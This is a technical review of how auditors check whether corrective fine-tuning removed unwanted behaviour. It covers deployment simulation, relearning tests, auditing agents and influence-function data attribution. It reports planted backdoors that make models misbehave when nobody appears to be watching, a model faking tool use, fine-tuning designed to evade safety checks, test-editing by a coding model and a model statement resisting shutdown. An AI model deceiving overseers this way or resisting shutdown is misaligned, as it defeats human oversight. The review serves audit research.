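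The bound holds only for the kind of prompt the auditor sampled, and only if the samples are independent. A hundred answers to each of eight questions give good estimates for those eight questions but little evidence about any other question.

Real use offers a much wider range of prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The model awaiting release then wrote the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team graded real traffic in the same way to check how well the simulated results had predicted it. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

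Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that no rate would change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

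Sampling is still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then reweight the results. If risky conversations made up 1% of traffic but half of the sample, each failure among them would be given a weight of one fiftieth. Oversampling would help only if auditors already knew which conversations were risky.

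Outsiders can use the method with public data, but it works poorly for agents. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated replies to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their average error was roughly threefold. Errors were about 37 times larger in the categories closest to agentic work, such as lying about tools. With internal data, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate a coding agent's tool responses, using a copy of the codebase and records of past tool calls. A judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

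An auditor could give the same openings from real conversations to the models from before and after a corrective update, then compare their responses to estimate how much the old behaviour has declined in ordinary use. This comparison would not explain why the behaviour declined, because real conversations differ in many cues at once.

### When training and test share a format

Ordinary safety tests are also easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to label transcripts, it classed at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. If the corrective examples had the same features, a model that learned to behave well only in that format would pass nearly every test.

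Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, studied how such cues distort experiments. They call a behaviour conditionalised on a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is much stronger with that pattern than across varied prompts without it. Inoculation prompting is especially prone to this distortion because removing its request for the unwanted behaviour before testing also changes the text of the prompt. The behaviour may then weaken because the request is gone or because the text is different.

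To tell these explanations apart, Riché and Warncke trained other copies of the model with an irrelevant line in the prompt, such as a fact about the planet Venus. The irrelevant lines noticeably suppressed some behaviours in five of seven experimental set-ups, slightly strengthened them in a sixth, and had inconclusive results in the seventh. In one set-up, the training answers were both French and playful, and a fixed prompt asked for playfulness. When tested without that prompt, the model lost much of its French as well as its playfulness. Using thousands of rephrasings of the prompt brought back most of the French and only a little of the playfulness. In most other set-ups, however, rephrasing also brought back the unwanted behaviour.

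Each of these results comes from a single training run on a fairly weak model. Riché and Warncke also think that inoculation prompting, when it works well, mostly works as intended. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports this view. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and prompts that called for the bad trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did. The change of format therefore accounts for part of the effect, and the size of that part varies between experiments.

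Probes that reuse the corrective template make a narrow lesson look broad. If an auditor tests the earlier model in one format and the corrected model in another, the change of format can look like an effect of training. Riché and Warncke recommend testing without any pattern from the training data, adding baselines trained with irrelevant prompts, and keeping the shift between training and test the same in every comparison. Removing the template's wording may not be enough, since they found that even the markers around a system prompt can act as a cue. Answers can also contain cues. Rao and colleagues found that a difference in answer length made their safety training look durable.

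### Relearning tests

The old behaviour may also remain but appear only in response to a cue that no auditor has guessed. A relearning test, which retrains the model on the bad behaviour, may still expose it. If the behaviour returns after less training than a similar model without that history would need, some trace of it probably remained in the weights. The test needs this comparison because almost any capable model will learn to cheat if trained on enough examples.

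Research on unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from models, has a way to test whether retraining recovers old knowledge or teaches it afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the other facts must still have been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same design, with 80% of the deleted material for retraining and 20% for testing. Behaviours are harder to divide this way, because a model taught one form of cheating may extend it to others even if it had never cheated before.

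Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, offer an explanation for such recoveries. They trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half in the text they generated. But they could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a prompt, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

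The two changes also depend differently on the step size η. A consistent push moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt after t steps, so the number of steps needed to suppress the behaviour is proportional to 1/η. Random noise moves them a distance proportional to η√t, so the internal representations last for a number of steps proportional to 1/η². With steps a third as large, the behaviour takes three times as long to disappear and the representations take nine times as long. A short correction with small steps is therefore likely to suppress a behaviour but leave most of the representations behind it in place.

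Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps of English-only training, but it recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before about step 100. When French returned later, the model relearned it much less readily.

### Training only a fraction of the weights

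Kane and colleagues turned relearning into an audit method. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, usually for 100 steps, but update only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. They then divide the model's score for the behaviour by the score it reaches when all those weights can change. At intermediate values of p, a model that already has the behaviour should learn it more fully than one that does not. The value must be intermediate because no model learns anything when too few weights can change, and every model learns so fast that the differences disappear when all of them can.

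The first test used five pairs of models built from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair had a hidden fault, such as ignoring dangers the user had mentioned, that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. The other model always behaved well. Ten attacks designed to expose the fault failed to distinguish the two models in each pair. Kane and colleagues then trained both models on 450 examples of the fault, without the prompt that triggered it, and updated 5% of the weights. After this training, the model with the hidden fault showed it more strongly than the other model in all five pairs. The method also distinguished seven model organisms in AuditBench, a public collection, from the model they were built on, even though the training examples only loosely resembled the hidden behaviours.

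Two larger models had faults that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27b-it, an open Google model, tends to express distress over long conversations. It recovered this behaviour with 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights, while two comparison models did not. With 5% of the weights, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, and 0.00 each for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. An earlier search had found prompts that triggered the false claims, but none that triggered the anger or the drug recommendations. This comparison between behaviours is weaker than the one between paired models, because anger and drug advice may be harder to teach.

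Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm, nor did they compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method requires examples of the suspected behaviour and does not identify the context that triggers that behaviour.

The natural comparison for a corrected model is the original model from before the fault arose. If the corrected coding model relearns to edit tests sooner than the original learns to, the correction left something behind, though not necessarily an active habit. Kane's models still misbehaved whenever the prompt suggested that nobody was watching, whereas Luo's had almost stopped using the old rules but could still understand them. Both kinds of model could relearn quickly. Fast relearning is therefore a reason to search harder for a trigger, but it can't be used to estimate how often the model will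 cheat after release.

Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B after other methods had been used to try to remove hazardous knowledge. Some versions recovered little of that knowledge only because their general behaviour had already collapsed. An auditor can check for this by teaching both models something harmless and unrelated. If the corrected model learns that slowly too, its slowness to relearn cheating is little evidence that the update removed it.

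### Agents that run the audit

Language models can help choose and run probes. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 tools for examining fine-tuned models and asked it to score each one for risk. Of the 13 models, eight had harmful fine-tuning designed to evade standard checks and five had benign fine-tuning. With all its tools, the agent detected the harmful ones in 56.2% of audits at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

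That false-alarm rate is based on little data. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models, so 1% is a single audit. When the team allowed no false alarms, detection fell to 6.2%. In a second design, a lead agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score. It detected 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false alarms, using only the training data and queries to the models. Some of the false alarms were partly justified, because benign fine-tuning had slightly weakened a model's safeguards.

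Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters when harmful cases are rare. If one fine-tuned model in 100 were harmful, and the test detected 56.2% of harmful models at that false-alarm rate, only about 36% of the models it flagged would be harmful.

An agent that could only compare the answers of the original and fine-tuned models detected 1.4% of the harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is little better than chance. An agent that could only read the training data detected 23.1%. Many of the models gave harmful answers only to prompts with a particular cue, such as a cipher, and the training data contained that cue.

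## What does an influence function measure?

An auditing agent can read the training data, but this does not show which examples changed the model. Data attribution tries to estimate that. The most direct method is to leave out one example, train again and see whether the behaviour changes, which takes a separate training run for every example. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model, without retraining. Statisticians introduced the technique in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to deep learning.

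### From one example's weight to a change in behaviour

Suppose training on n examples finds the weights θ* that give the lowest average loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

Here ℓ(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on example zᵢ. The gradient, or slope, of L is zero at θ*, because otherwise a small change in θ would reduce L further.

Now reduce the weight of one example, z, by a small amount ε, so that training minimises L(θ) − εℓ(z, θ). Setting ε to 1/n removes the example completely. The lowest point moves to new weights θ(ε), where the gradient is again zero:

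∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast the lowest point moves:

dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian of the average loss, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. When a training example is removed, the weights move only slightly where the loss curves sharply, because a small movement makes up for the missing example, and further where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang compare this effect to "resistance" from the other training points.

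The last step turns the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour. Let φ(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on a particular answer. Removing z then changes φ by approximately

(1/n) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

If φ is the coding model's loss on an honest bug report, a positive score means removing z would make the report less probable.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on a logistic regression classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image and retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The formula's assumptions held because the loss in logistic regression has only one lowest point.

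### A worked example

Suppose a model consists of a single number, θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 by squared error. The average loss is lowest at the mean, which is 4. The loss on the last example is (θ − 10)², so its gradient at 4 is 2(4 − 10) = −12. The Hessian is 2, because every squared error has a second derivative of 2. Removing the 10 should therefore move θ by

(1/4) × (1/2) × (−12) = −1.5

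which gives an estimate of 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

The estimate is too small because the formula is linear in ε. If the 10 loses ε of its weight, the exact optimum is (4 − 10ε)/(1 − ε). At ε = 0 this falls at a rate of 6 per unit of ε, and the formula uses that rate up to ε = 1/4. The true rate increases with ε because the 10 also contributes to the curvature, so reducing its weight lowers the curvature and the optimum moves faster. For a mean, removing a fraction f of the data shifts the result by 1/(1 − f) times the estimate. The true shift is only 0.25% larger than the estimate if we remove one example in 400, but twice the estimate if we remove half the data.

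The formula also uses a linear approximation to get from the change in weights to the change in behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is the squared error on a new value of 3. At θ = 4 this error is 1 and its gradient is 2, so the predicted change in θ of −1.5 gives a predicted change in error of 2 × (−1.5) = −3. The squared error would then be −2, which is impossible. Retraining actually moves θ to 2, which is as far from 3 as 4 is, so the error is still 1.

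### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has about 125 million weights, so its Hessian has roughly 16 quadrillion entries. Because of this size, every method for language models approximates the Hessian.

Gradient similarity ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score is then the inner product of two gradients, which also gives the side effects of a single training step. Researchers often divide it by the lengths of the gradients to get a cosine similarity. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, uses this version.

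TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients. It gives less weight to directions that the gradients of many examples and queries share, so a match in an unusual direction counts for more.

K-FAC treats each layer separately. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the input to the layer and the gradient of the loss at its output. K-FAC assumes that the two vary independently, so it can replace the layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. For a GPT-2 small layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, that part of the Hessian has about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two matrices together have about 10 million. EK-FAC improves the estimate by measuring the curvature again along the directions that K-FAC finds, which takes another pass through the data.

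In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous maximum of 300 million. In one case, they looked for the pretraining passages that most influenced an AI assistant's statement that it did not want researchers to shut it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the statement but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the statement but had a similar theme.

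Even so, the estimates depended on the order of words. Influence fell almost to zero when the team reversed the order of key phrases.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Language models meet neither condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

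*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to three causes. Retraining usually starts from random weights, while the formula describes a change from the current ones. Practical versions also add a constant, called damping, to the curvature, which keeps the weights close to where they are. Finally, a model whose training stopped early would change with more training, even on the same data.

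Bae and colleagues found that influence functions are good at estimating the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the trained model would respond to losing an example if its weights and other predictions had to stay close to their current values. A score for a corrective example therefore describes a small adjustment to the corrected model, not what the correction would have taught without that example. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations inside a model, so an example that pushed the model towards one lesson early in training might have a low score at the end.

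Scores also depend on chance. *f-INE* (2025) shuffled the order of the training data and found that the same example had high influence when it came early and much less when it came late. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose estimating how an example affects the range of models that repeated training could produce. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another barely changed the average but made predictions vary much more between runs. A corrective example could likewise affect how reliably a model learns the correction, and a score based on the average would not show this.

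Mlodozeniec and colleagues also strengthen the case for the formula by showing that, after long enough training, it approximates unrolled differentiation, even when the loss has many low points. Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through every training step. It tends to be more accurate than the formula but takes a lot of computation for long training runs. Many corrective updates are short, so auditors may be able to use it.

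Adding up influence estimates can also understate the effect of removing a group of examples. If the worked example had a second 10, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 would be 5.2. Removing one 10 would lower the mean by 1.2, and removing the other would lower it by a further 2, for a total of 3.2. The formula predicts a fall of 0.96 for each, or 1.92 in total. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that estimates for groups were usually too small in real classifiers too, although groups with larger estimates tended to have larger effects.

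The standard method adds up the individual scores as if the examples acted independently. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples to account for overlap in their effects on the behaviour. This matched the results of retraining better than the standard method did in all six of their tests on small models. Ignoring overlap is likely to be a serious problem for the coding correction, because its 400 examples all show much the same conduct. Each could have a low score even if together they changed the model a lot. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples.

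### Do influential examples have the right property?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the data that taught a model something specific. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each property they wanted to trace, they split the training sentences into those with it and those without it.

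Four of the properties were grammatical, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself". The others were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A sentence had a factual property if it named both items, in this case Warsaw and Poland. When the team removed these sentences, it also removed sentences that named only one of the two, unless that name was very common.

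They then trained one model on everything and another without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the other got wrong, since the missing sentences had probably taught the model to answer these. Without this check, a failure to find the sentences might mean only that the model had learned the property elsewhere.

Each query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed as little as possible. The team calculated a training sentence's influence on each, then subtracted its influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. This influence contrast cancels much of what the sentences share, such as the boy and the injury, and leaves mainly the support for "himself" over "herself".

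The table gives results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property, on average.

| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy without the property's sentences | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
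| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four. EK-FAC produced almost the same rankings in a smaller comparison, so it was left out of the main tests. For facts, TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC, but no method exceeded 35% with the same training data or 26% with Wikipedia.

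The team's baseline was BM25, a keyword search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query. It found sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly, probably because there are only a few such pronouns. It matched K-FAC on the "which" questions and did worse than the best influence method on everything else.

However, the comparison on facts put keyword search at a disadvantage. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the contrast led the search to favour any sentence that mentioned France. Keyword search improved substantially when the team ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. For facts, the influence methods gave similar rankings with or without the contrast, but they needed it for reflexive pronouns and "anymore".

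The retraining check is also weaker for facts. On Wikipedia, removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model lost 261 facts but gained 158 others, so some of the 261 may have been lost for unrelated reasons. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so it is hard to tell how many.

Many highly ranked sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself", because both link a male pronoun to the boy. For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a name more weight in a short text.

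### Sentences that teach without showing

A low score in this test could mean that the method failed, or that the model learned from sentences without the property. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated the second possibility in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using 15 grammatical patterns and five small models that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences with EK-FAC, set aside those that directly showed a pattern, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Then they retrained each model and tested it on new sentence pairs.

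For every pattern and every model, removing the pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search also lowered accuracy less. The effect was fairly specific to each pattern, since removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points after removing another pattern's.

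For every pattern, at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences showed the pattern directly. An auditor who looked only for direct examples would therefore miss many of the sentences that influenced the model.

The patterns with the largest losses were generally those the models had barely learned. The models preferred the correct sentence in only 31% of pairs for one kind of question, so the removed sentences may have supported a fragile tendency rather than a grammatical rule. The experiment also tested large groups of sentences, so it does not show that any single sentence's score was accurate.

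### What a ranking can separate

Grosse and colleagues suggest that influential training examples "can help separate out different hypotheses for why an output was generated". This works when they ask whether a model copied a phrase or drew on an abstract theme, because different training text would be influential in each case. But the different lessons a model could have learned from a correction are often supported by the same examples, so identifying those examples doesn't show which lesson it learned.

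Suppose an auditor had perfect influence scores for the 400 coding examples and used them to find which ones made the model honest on a new task with an announced check. Every example contains the announcement, the template and an honest reply, so each supports "do not cheat", "do not cheat where checks are visible" and the lesson about format equally well. The scores might correctly rank examples with similar bugs highest, but that would not help the auditor choose between the lessons.

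The auditor could instead measure influence on a casual task where the model isn't told its work will be checked. The model would behave differently there depending on which lesson it had learned, but the auditor could see the difference just by running the model on that task.

An influence ranking is more useful when the possible lessons depend on different examples. Suppose 200 of the corrective examples contain bugs that can be fixed honestly, and the responses repair the program without touching the tests. The other 200 are impossible tasks, and the responses report failure. The auditor then asks the corrected model for a figure from a damaged data file, and the model admits that it can't provide one. Most of the support for this answer should come from the failure reports if the model learned to admit failure more often, but the honest repairs should also contribute if it learned not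 to cheat.

The failure reports would also use words similar to those in the model's answer, so they might rank highly whichever lesson the model had learned. The auditor can reduce this problem by subtracting each example's influence on a made-up figure from its influence on the honest answer. Comparing the ranking with that of a keyword search would show how much of it comes from shared vocabulary.

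Because the correction used only 400 examples, the auditor can also repeat it without the failure reports. If the model still admits that the file is damaged, "admit failure more often" becomes a less likely explanation. That explanation remains possible, because the 200 repairs alone might teach the model a different lesson than the full set did.

No choice of examples to remove can separate two cues that appear in every example. For that, the auditor has to change what the examples contain. Koh and Liang derived a second formula for this case. Replacing example z with an edited version z′ changes the behaviour by approximately

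(1/n) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z, θ*) − ∇ℓ(z′, θ*)]

The auditor could replace the announcement in every training example with the neutral sentence from the matched test prompts, then estimate the effect on honesty in tasks without visible checks. Honesty there should rise if the original lesson depended on the announcement, and change little if the model had already learned not to cheat anywhere. Because the influence formula is based on small changes and editing all 400 examples is a large one, it would be safer to retrain on the edited examples and measure the difference directly.

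## Can attribution find the examples that taught an unwanted lesson?

The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo 2 language models together with their training data and copies saved between stages of training. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used these to trace a fault that nobody had planted. Their paper, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

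The fault appeared when the developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 378,000 preference pairs. Before this training, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them when they came alone but often complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. For one request, adding a word limit raised compliance from 0% to 95%.

### Matching a behaviour to training pairs

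Xiao and Aranguri described both the behaviour and each training pair as a difference in activations. For the behaviour, they took a prompt that the model refused before preference training and answered afterwards. They ran both responses through the model from before that training, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted:

b = a(response after training) − a(response before training)

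They treated each training pair in the same way:

d = a(accepted response) − a(rejected response)

They then averaged b over 150 prompts to get what they call a probe, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between d and the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was harmful, the accepted response complied and the rejected response refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response was the refusal.

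To test whether the top pairs had caused the behaviour, they removed the highest-ranked 30,000, about 8% of the data, and repeated the preference training. Harmful responses to 120 requests from real conversations fell by 63%. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by a language-model judge, or by a method that compares gradients, had less effect. However, both methods did better than the probe in the test that removed the fewest pairs.

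Ranking all the pairs with the probe cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The $30 does not include building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers sampled 400 responses to each of 8,000 candidates, or 3.2 million responses in total. The gradient method also used these prompts, but the judge did not need them.

Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, compared with 63% from filtering, with a small loss in math performance. Swapping also trains the model to refuse, so the extra reduction isn't evidence of what the original pairs taught. The filtering result is the better measure of their effect.

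The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that contained a response from any of four language models, out of the 20 that wrote the responses. This probably removed much more data. If all 20 had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would have contained a response from at least one of the four.

### Forecasting what a dataset will teach

An auditor can also look for unwanted lessons before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space that ideally represents a recognisable concept, such as refusal or religious language.

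The team grouped related features and measured how much more often each group appeared in accepted responses than in rejected ones. They compared this difference in one part of the dataset with the difference elsewhere, to correct for general tendencies such as accepted responses being longer and so activating more features. A group that appears mainly in accepted responses should become more common after training.

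Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's announcement of the method, reports that its forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9) in how far groups of features shifted after training. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared how the models from before and after training responded to prompts from the same dataset. The result concerns features in one model's responses to familiar prompts, so it does not mean that an auditor would catch 90% of unwanted behaviours.

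R² was 0.58 for forecasts about particular kinds of prompt. This lower figure matters more for auditing a correction, because the lessons a model might have learned often differ only in which prompts they apply to. Bhalla and colleagues expected these forecasts to be harder, since a kind of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The method still found context-specific behaviours that ordinary tests would miss. For example, after training, the model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed. It also produced more links when users asked for help with sensitive subjects, and nearly all were invented.

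Finding these behaviours was easier than preventing them. The team tried to suppress four context-specific behaviours during training, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. They had more success with a fault they planted themselves. Rewriting 5% of the training data to mention goblins made the model mention them in about half of its responses, and several interventions greatly reduced this. However, the team built its goblin vector from separate examples of the known fault, so the result is better evidence that the repairs work than that the search does.

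### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

An ordinary influence function usually starts from the loss on a particular answer, which has many properties besides the one an auditor cares about. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge by encouraging violence. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. When the researchers grouped the influential training examples by their features, the top groups for the ordinary method included legal terms, tax relief and food, which had more to do with the answer's incidental details than with its malice.

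Concept Influence replaces the loss with the strength of a chosen concept in the model's activations:

φ(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here a(x, θ) is the activation vector for test input x, and v is the direction for the concept, such as "evil". The rest of the influence formula stays the same, so the score estimates how a training example affects the concept rather than the exact words of the answer. For the revenge question, the top groups were now about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

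The team tested the rankings on four datasets, each half benign examples and half bad ones, such as harmful medical advice or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the model and had another model score how evil its answers were. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

Kowal and colleagues also show how the formula leads to much cheaper methods. If we ignore curvature and the way activations depend on the weights, the score reduces to the inner product of v with the gradient of the training loss at the activations. Replacing that gradient with a difference in activations gives

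v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

This is close to the method used on OLMo 2, which compares accepted and rejected responses instead. Dropping the model's own response makes the calculation about 20 times as fast as Concept Influence. But the fast version sometimes failed when the bad examples were on a very different subject from the behaviour, such as when mathematical mistakes made a model more evil.

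On real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, the fastest version did best. Training on all of the data raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that this version ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. The model was never very harmful, so this is mainly evidence that most of the data wasn't needed to teach it to follow instructions.

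Concept Influence also requires the auditor to choose the direction v in advance. For the coding correction, an auditor could rank examples by their effect on a direction for honesty, but the ranking would not show that the model had learned to respond to the announced check.

### Bad examples and influential examples

One way to test an attribution method without retraining is to plant bad examples in a dataset and measure how many the method finds. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested representation gradient tracing this way. Their method describes each example by two vectors: the activation at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss at the activation for the first token of the response. It ranks training examples by how closely their vectors match those for a bad answer.

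In one test, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a mix of 250 harmful examples and 4,750 benign ones. On average, 99.6% of the 100 examples the method ranked highest were harmful, compared with 42.5% for the best competing method and 5.6% for a standard influence function. Choosing at random would give 5%. The method also found nearly all the examples with a planted trigger word.

These results show that the method can identify examples of a known kind, but not which of the harmful examples mattered most or whether the model would have behaved well if trained without the top 100.

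*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, by researchers at EleutherAI, shows why the difference matters. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples, all of them bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. The table shows the results of removing a fifth of the data and retraining, with 12 runs for each condition.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
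|---|---|
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to the WildGuard classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to the same classifier | About 47% |

A model trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned. These examples seem to have diluted the effect of stronger ones. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking, since training on a tenth of the data with higher estimated influence generally produced more misalignment.

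Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated. Removing examples based on another model's scores usually had less effect than using the model's own scores. An auditor should therefore compute influence on the corrected model itself.

The EleutherAI team could not explain why some examples were more influential than others. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those properties changed misalignment less than selecting by influence.

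In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee found a different ranking of methods when they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | None | 18.7% |
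| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The influence function did little better than chance here. The judge had an easier task than the classifier in the EleutherAI study, because removing the bad half of a mixed dataset leaves nothing to cause misalignment. But this does not fully explain the difference between the studies. The EleutherAI study also included a test on an even mixture of good and bad advice, where influence scores filtered the data at least as well as WildGuard, which identified the bad advice almost perfectly. The two studies used different models, judges and measures of influence, so it is unclear which method an auditor should expect to work best.

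In both studies, bad examples differed in their effects. In the table, the activation method removed fewer bad examples than the influence function, yet left the model with half as many misaligned answers.

### When filtering does nothing

In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee studied seven ordinary chatbot behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples. For each behaviour, they then removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest and trained again.

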